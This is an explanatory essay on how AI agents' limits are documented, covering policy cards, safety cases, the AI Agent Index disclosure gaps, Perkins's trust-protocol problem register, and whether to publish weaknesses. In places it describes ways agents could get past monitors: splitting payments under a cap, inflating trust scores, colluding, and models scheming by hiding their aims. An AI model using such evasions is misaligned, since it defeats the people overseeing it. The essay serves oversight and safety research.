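Other groups use the same name for more formats. A project called *Agent Cards* documents an agent's behaviour, memory, tools and governance, while a separate format, also called *Agent Cards*, also covers planning and error recovery. A buyer who asks a vendor for an "agent card" should therefore list the information they need, because the vendor may otherwise send an A2A card, which is closer to an advertisement.

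### Rules, arguments and lists of problems

A policy card records the rules for one agent in a file that software can read. In the version that *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes, each rule names an actor, an action, a resource, a condition and an effect. The effect must be "allow", "deny" or "require escalation". The firm's rule would require escalation when the invoice agent tries to pay a supplier more than €500. The card can also specify what evidence to log and how long to keep it. Any exception needs a named approver, a reason and a time limit.

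Mavračić includes a program that checks each card for missing or inconsistent entries. It rejects a card that expires before it takes effect, or one that schedules logs for deletion before the next review. Like Progent's validation tools, the program would accept the €500 rule, which lets a split invoice through. The card's ten sections cover rules, monitoring and changes, but none is specifically for known ways around the rules. The firm still needs a monitor to enforce the card, because an agent may read the rules and not follow them.

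A safety case would show how the entry for the cap supports a larger conclusion. For example, the firm might argue that misuse of the agent will cost it at most €13,000. This depends on the bank enforcing the daily limit and on somebody noticing misuse within two working days. The firm's tests support the first claim, but nothing yet supports the second. Setting out the argument makes this gap clear. However, whoever writes a safety case usually wants the system approved, so somebody else should look for evidence against it.

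Registers of open problems start from the weaknesses instead. Perkins's list for the Kinetic Trust Protocol and the Kantara Initiative's list of identity risks are both drafts of such registers. The firm can use them to learn about a problem before it loses any money. But a general entry on "identity drift" does not show whether the invoice agent's credential is out of date, so the firm would need to write its own entry with its own figures. Researchers also disagree about whether to grade such problems, make them public or keep them on record permanently.

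An entry should state what kind of weakness it describes, because this affects when to review it. The firm should review a defect in one product when the vendor releases a fix, and a trade-off when its drawbacks change, for example if late payments start to drive suppliers away. A monitor that can only block actions can never make an agent pay a valid invoice, so an entry on this limit needs no review unless the firm changes the mechanism.

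### How much developers disclose

Few developers publish this kind of information about their agents. Of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index, only four had their own system card, 25 had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no public information on third-party testing.

These figures cover what developers had made public by 31 December 2025, which may be less than what they had tested. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they could find no public information, and "None" only when they had confirmed something did not exist. They read documentation and watched demonstrations but did not run experiments on the agents. Seven researchers divided the work by topic instead of by agent, and at least one other person reviewed each entry. They resolved discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 entries. They gave the companies four weeks to send corrections, but received substantive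 comments on only four of the 30 agents.

The count of four system cards could be as low as two, depending on how strictly one applies the index's rule that tests of a model alone generally do not count as tests of an agent. For Claude Code, one of the four agents, the evidence is a section on agentic misuse in the system card for a model, Claude Opus 4.5. Elsewhere, the same paper counts only two agents with a dedicated card, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

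The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page identifies 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy. Even in this group, developers disclosed safety tests of the agent itself for only four.

Across all 30 agents, 135 of the 240 safety entries had no information. The share was highest for business workflow agents, at 66%, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. For example, HubSpot reported in the documentation for its Breeze agents that an outside company had tried to break into the system, but gave neither the method nor the results. A firm looking for an invoice agent would probably choose one from the business group.

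Some of the index's other figures have changed since its release. In February 2026, the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* gave 198 entries without information and five agents with known security incidents or concerns, while the paper now gives 227 and eight. The counts of four, 25 and 23 have not changed. The index seems to have no later edition, so it does not cover anything developers have published in 2026.

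Developers may also be disclosing less about the underlying models. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index found that developers' average transparency had fallen and that they were most secretive about training data and computing power.

### What the law requires

Legal duties to disclose an agent's limits depend mainly on what the agent is for. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to prepare detailed technical documentation, tell the businesses that use a system about its limitations, and monitor their systems after sale. These duties do not apply yet, but when they do, they should cover an agent that screens job applicants and probably not one that only pays invoices.

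US federal banking agencies issued new guidance in April 2026 on how banks should manage the risks of their models. As Hsu and colleagues note, it excludes generative and agentic AI. Banks can still ask for evidence about an agent, but this guidance does not specify what evidence to request.

A firm that wants to know an invoice agent's limits will therefore usually have to ask the vendor before it buys. It could ask for the test results, with the date and the version tested, and for a list of known failures. The contract could require the vendor to report any change that affects either.

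## Why researchers disagree about documenting limits

A vendor that agrees to describe its agent's limits must still decide who grades them, whether to call them permanent, how much to publish, and whether to fill in a fixed form or write an argument. Researchers have debated the last question in print, but their disagreement on the other three shows mainly in what they do.

### Who should grade a weakness

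Perkins, the designer of the Kinetic Trust Protocol, has assessed its limitations in unusual detail. This little-known proposal would give each agent a trust score based on its history and on readings from the computers it runs on. An agent could take an action only if the action's risk rating did not exceed the agent's score. In a draft register from November 2025, Perkins sorts the protocol's first 14 problems using six labels.

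| Label | Perkins's definition, in brief | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | A mathematical or architectural solution exists | 2 |
| Mitigated | The risk is lower but remains | 6 |
| Bounded | The failure stays within an acceptable scope | 2 |
| External | The problem needs expertise outside computer science | 3 |
| Open | Nobody has a satisfactory solution yet | 1 |
| Unsolvable | There is a fundamental trade-off that people must accept | 0 |

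One "solved" problem is the time it takes to calculate a score. The protocol would calculate scores in the background and issue each agent a pass that lasts 1 to 10 seconds, so that checking an action takes less than a millisecond. Perkins assumes that a conventional check takes 10 milliseconds, checking a pass takes 0.5 milliseconds and calculating a new score takes 50 milliseconds. Under these assumptions, the scheme saves computing time if an agent makes more than 50/(10 − 0.5) ≈ 5.3 requests while a pass is valid.

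Perkins calls these inputs typical values but still asks engineers to measure the system in real use. If the invoice agent makes 200 tool calls in an eight-hour day, or about one every two and a half minutes, then by the same formula the scheme would use more computing time than it saved.

Perkins describes the remaining questions about this problem as optimisation, but one of them concerns security. Nobody has worked out how quickly a pass must expire to keep the protocol's guarantees. An attacker who took over an agent could use its old authority until the pass expired.

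The other "solved" problem is how to trust the system when it is first installed. Perkins's answer is a ceremony in which at least five of seven trustees typically take part after proving their identities in person. The register still includes the question of what to do if someone discovers years later that the ceremony was compromised.

Perkins labels collusion between agents "mitigated" because low-scoring agents could do little to raise each other's scores and software would look for suspicious groups. The entry includes no test of either defence, and Perkins still asks how to distinguish colluders from agents that work together legitimately. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the defences would stop most collusion or hardly any.

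The register does give a figure for another "mitigated" problem, in which an attacker slowly changes what the system classifies as normal. Perkins puts the chance of detection at 99.76%, assuming five independent detectors that each catch 70% of attacks. If all five missed the same tenth of attacks because of a shared blind spot, the chance could not exceed 90%.

Independent study can replace such assumptions with measurements. ERC-8004's designers acknowledged that Sybil attacks were possible, but outsiders estimated how many ratings came from suspected Sybils. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems. It recommends that people outside the company also review its safety case, explicitly to find flaws.

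Outsiders also need access to what they are supposed to check. OpenAI has proposed limits on how capable AI systems may become, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. It published its own models' progress on this measure to help create a common standard. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that outsiders cannot verify the values because they come from the company's internal code.

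There is also a good case for letting designers evaluate their own systems, since they know them best and few outsiders will spend weeks studying an obscure proposal without pay. *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, a collection of expert views, summarises a related argument by Buhl and colleagues that the developer is best placed to determine reasonable safety procedures. Outsiders can also misjudge a system they did not build. For example, when Kamath and colleagues compared AgentSpec with their own monitor, AgentSpec's result depended partly on how well they had translated the rules into AgentSpec's language.

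Perkins does not claim that designers should have the last word. In the register, Perkins states each problem as a sceptic would and invites outsiders to find more. But inviting them takes little effort, and until somebody accepts, the labels remain Perkins's own.

An industry body could be a compromise. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a safety standards body by early 2027. It might be independent of any one of these companies, but it would be less clearly independent of the three as a group.

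The best evidence on who should grade problems would come from comparing labels with later incidents. Outside experts could grade the same problems without seeing the designers' labels, and a researcher could then check whose labels better predicted which problems caused harm. If 20% of the problems that designers call "mitigated" led to incidents, compared with 40% of those they call "open", a study would need about 80 problems with each label to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Perkins's register is far too small by itself, so the study would have to combine many registers that use the same labels.

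### Permanent limit or unfinished work

How a weakness is classified affects who has to act. If the software is unfinished, the vendor must finish it, and the firm needs only a temporary safeguard. If the weakness is a trade-off, the firm's owner must choose which error to accept. If no version of the mechanism could do the job, the firm must add a different mechanism.

Perkins's register shows how hard it is to apply such labels consistently. It defines "unsolvable" as a fundamental trade-off that people must accept. Several entries seem to fit that definition, at least in part, but have other labels.

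| Problem | Perkins's assessment | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Agents learn to raise their scores without becoming trustworthy | It may be unsolvable in the general case | "Mitigated" and "open" in the entry, "mitigated+" in the summary |
| A hospital emergency looks like a cyberattack | All security systems face this fundamental trade-off | "Mitigated", with the ethical question "external" |
| Trust requires observation, which reduces privacy | Any trust system involves some loss of privacy | "Mitigated" |
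| The protocol assumes a Western idea of trust | It is not a solvable problem | "Partially addressed" and "open" in the entry, "partial" in the summary |

The summary covers 22 problems, eight of them missing from the first table. Its key drops the label "unsolvable" and adds "partial" and "mitigated+", which means that a problem also needs governance or policy measures.

A risk can be "mitigated", or reduced, even if nobody can eliminate it, but a buyer cannot tell from the word whether to expect a fix. If the invoice agent's vendor described the risk of forged emails as "mitigated", the firm might wait for the next version when it should be calling its suppliers.

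Researchers also label the same problem differently. Perkins calls the conflict between trust and privacy "mitigated", *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls a similar tension intrinsic, and Huang and colleagues think privacy and transparency are compatible. They are partly describing different things. A firm can reduce how much its logs reveal, as Huang and colleagues hope, even if it must always observe something to assess an agent.

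Hu, Rong and Van Kleek treat the failure of reputation for agents as a limit that better models will not remove. If they are right, a firm should spend its money on constraints rather than wait for a better reputation system.

On the other side, Michael and Roesner treat the gaps in today's permission systems as unfinished engineering. Calling these gaps "unsolvable" could discourage people from closing them and give vendors an excuse to stop trying. Even a proved limit holds only under certain conditions. Cheng and Friedman's theorem, for example, covers only scores that treat everyone alike.

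Safety engineers can act without settling whether a limit is permanent. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain that engineers first try to eliminate a hazard, then reduce its likelihood or severity, and finally document the risk that remains. A named "risk owner" decides whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it. Under British safety regulation, a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the owner may stop when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

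If false bank records cost the firm an average of €2,400 a year, and telephone checks costing €500 a year would halve that loss, the firm should make the calls. If removing the remaining €1,200 would cost €50,000 a year, the firm could accept the loss and review the decision when prices change. It can make both decisions without knowing whether forged emails are a permanent problem.

This approach works less well when the person who accepts the risk does not bear the loss. The firm's owner might accept occasional delays that a small supplier cannot afford. Feakins and colleagues say that regulators, users and developers should decide how much residual risk to tolerate, but an invoice agent has no regulator of its own. They also recognise that multiplying probability by severity seems to give an infinite risk for an AI system with even a tiny chance of causing a global catastrophe. They again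 apply the "reasonably practicable" principle, which in such a case leaves much to the risk owner's judgement.

Feakins and colleagues were not replying to Perkins, and neither discusses the other's labels, but evidence could show which labels are right. Anyone who calls a limit impossible to remove should provide a proof and state its conditions. One system that met those conditions without having the limit would refute the label. Trade-offs can be tested in a similar way. In Claude Code, adding a second check to the fast filter reduced wrong blocks but let more overeager actions through. If a later version kept the reduction in wrong blocks without letting more overeager actions through, that would show that part of the trade-off came from unfinished engineering.

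### Publish or withhold

The usual argument for publishing a security system's design comes from cryptography. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtained the whole system, as long as the key stayed secret. Keeping a design secret is difficult, and outside experts can look for flaws in a published one. If a key leaks, users can replace it without redesigning the cipher.

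A good cipher stays secure even when attackers know how it works, because they still need the key to read a message. A scoring rule usually has no secret key, so an operator who knows how it works also knows what to fake. For example, anyone who reads Sharif's proposal for payment limits can see that 60 small payments earn the full bonus.

Secrecy would not hide that rule for long. An operator that could see its score could make a few payments and watch how much each one added. Secrecy would also keep honest operators from knowing what to improve and outsiders from checking whether the formula was sensible or fair.

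Perkins tries to combine openness with unpredictability. The protocol's specification would be public, with no hidden capabilities or secret modes, but the weights in the score would vary at random within limits. Operators could not know the current weights in advance, although anyone could verify the calculation afterwards.

Suppose the score combines an agent's success rate, which its operator has inflated to 95, with a score of 40 for length of service. If each weight can vary between 0.4 and 0.6, the total varies from 62 to 73, so an operator who needs 70 cannot be sure of passing. But an honest agent with the same figures cannot be sure of passing either, and random weights do not stop an operator who can inflate both figures.

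It is better to publish the rule and keep secret which cases somebody will check. Perkins also proposes this, through random human reviews of highly trusted agents. If the firm's clerk reviews a random 10% of payments and recognises every diverted one, a thief who diverts 40 payments has a 1.5% chance of avoiding all the reviews (0.9⁴⁰). Knowing the rate does not help the thief much. The random selection serves as Kerckhoffs's key, and the clerk can change it every day.

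Security researchers who find a flaw in a particular product often use coordinated disclosure, which means telling the vendor privately and allowing it time to prepare a fix, often 90 days, before publishing the details. This suits a defect like EchoLeak, which Microsoft could patch. It is less useful for a weakness that no patch will remove, because there is no natural date on which publishing becomes safe.

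In that case, the firm can decide whom to tell about the weakness instead of when to publish it. Its bank and clerk need to know that splitting an invoice can get a payment past the cap, but posting this on the firm's website would mainly help dishonest suppliers. If the vendor's product checks payments only one at a time, however, the vendor should tell all its customers, since they may be relying on the same weak rule.

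OpenAI's guidelines for training its most advanced models take a similar approach to incidents. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜 reports for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that OpenAI would notify affected outsiders as soon as possible, give employees a way to request the original records, and publish its findings when the investigation ends. Waiting to publish protects an investigation in progress, but it also lets the company decide when the investigation is over.

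Published weaknesses may also reach AI systems that could exploit them. Language models learn from text on the internet, so an account of how to get a payment past a monitor could end up in a future model's training data. Designers of AI benchmarks often put a unique marker called a canary string in their files so that developers can filter them out of training data. Accounts of agents' weaknesses could be marked in the same way, since a model might learn the tricks from them or learn to imitate the agents they describe. One argument against this is that an invoice agent needs to know how a fraud works to recognise one. A filter also would not stop an agent from finding the same page through a web search.

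An experiment could measure how much protection secrecy gives. Two teams would have the same time and money to raise a bad agent's score, but only one would see the scoring rule. If both succeeded about equally fast, secrecy would offer little protection and the designer should publish the rule. If the informed team was much faster, the designer would have to weigh that against the number of flaws outside readers found. To study the effect of including accounts of weaknesses in training data, researchers could train two copies of a small model, one with those accounts and one without. They could then test how often each copy evades a monitor and how often it recognises a fraud.

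### Checklist or argument

A standard form makes missing information easy to see. Staufer and colleagues could count the missing entries in their AI Agent Index because they looked for the same information about every agent. But even a complete form does not show whether the answers, taken together, mean the system is safe. A safety case sets out an explicit argument that the system is safe, but its author can make it persuasive by choosing favourable evidence.

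British regulators introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries followed. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl and colleagues explore using safety cases for the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They see them as more flexible than fixed rules, but recognise that rules are easier to enforce, more transparent and cheaper to follow.

Feakins and colleagues strongly defend safety cases but criticise how AI researchers use them. They object to a proposal by Clymer and colleagues to turn safety-case arguments into "hard standards", because a safety case should change with the system and its use. For instance, a standard might require an invoice agent to reject all 299 planted forgeries in a test. That would be easy to enforce, but vendors could keep passing the test after thieves had changed their methods.

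Critics mainly complain that AI researchers tend to start arguing for a system's safety too late, after a developer has built it. The argument is then just that the system is safe because tests found nothing dangerous. Aircraft are safe because engineers reduced hazards throughout the design process, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. A safety case written at the end can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision somebody has already made.

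Ryan Greenblatt doubts that safety cases are the right document for AI companies to publish. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he prefers a risk report, which collects evidence about current and near-future risks, whether or not that evidence is reassuring. He argues that researchers who set out to write a safety case will start looking for reasons to call a model safe. He also expects developers to write bad safety cases, and doubts that pointing this out would alarm people enough to make them act.

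Greenblatt thinks companies are unlikely to produce convincing safety cases for very powerful AI in time. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* argues that they would need security strong enough to resist the most capable nation-states. They would also need to rule out scheming, in which a model hides its real aims, and known methods are unlikely to provide enough evidence for that.

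Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case also involves gathering evidence about risks throughout development. They see Greenblatt's objection as a version of the familiar warning about paper safety. Their reply answers his claim that safety cases distract from evidence, but not his prediction about how companies will behave. A developer under commercial pressure may still write the document without gathering the evidence, especially since frontier AI lacks the established standards that guide safety cases in other industries.

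The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* accepts that a developer might include a safety case in its risk report, along with criticism of it. Joshua Clymer, whose work helped bring safety cases to AI, says safety cases have clarified his thinking about risks, but he too prefers risk reports for now because they are less work and more politically realistic. An anonymous expert quoted in *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases* defends requiring safety cases, arguing that developers who want to release their systems should have to explain why that is safe.

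A persuasive argument can also make its conclusion seem more certain than it is. Barrett and colleagues studied a seven-component fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. If all seven components must hold and their errors are independent, 95% confidence in each gives only about 70% confidence in the conclusion (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70). Reaching 95% overall requires about 99.3% confidence in each component, which the researchers think would be very hard to achieve.

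Separate arguments for the same claim could help. If two arguments each had an 80% chance of being sound and their errors were independent, there would be a 96% chance that at least one was sound. That advantage shrinks if both rely on the same evidence, just as three payment checks are less useful if they all rely on the same supplier file.

OpenAI has adopted safety cases while trying to guard against one-sided arguments. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published on 28 September 2026, says structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

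Under the guidelines, a colleague outside the group that wrote the case must look for flaws in it and assess the risk separately in a dissent report, as 卜 describes. The training team must respond. The reviewers, who include the chief scientist and the head of safety, can each veto the run, and auditors must have enough access to check the case.

A dissent report addresses Greenblatt's worry directly, because it gives somebody the job of arguing the other side. That person still works for the company, as do the people with vetoes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases, that its internal Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. thezvi is unsure whether the September plan would be enough, but thinks carrying it out in full would be a large improvement.

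Risk reports can be selective too. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an outside review of Anthropic's new safety policy and first risk report, found that the 104-page report left out some risks. The reviewer proposed adding a standard section, "Risks Not Considered", that gives a reason for each omission. This would add a checklist item to a free-form report, and it would work equally well in a safety case. The firm could add the same section to its own record and list risks such as an employee helping a thief.

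Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, partly because serious accidents are rare. Researchers could run a smaller test by planting 30 faults in an invoice agent and its set-up. Separate teams, not told what the faults were, would document the agent using a form, a safety case or a risk report. Independent readers would then each use one document to decide how much money to entrust to the agent. The best format would reveal the most faults and lead to the fewest bad decisions, after allowing for how long it took to write. To test Greenblatt's main worry, the researchers could pay some of the teams only if the readers approved the agent, and see which format's results worsened most.
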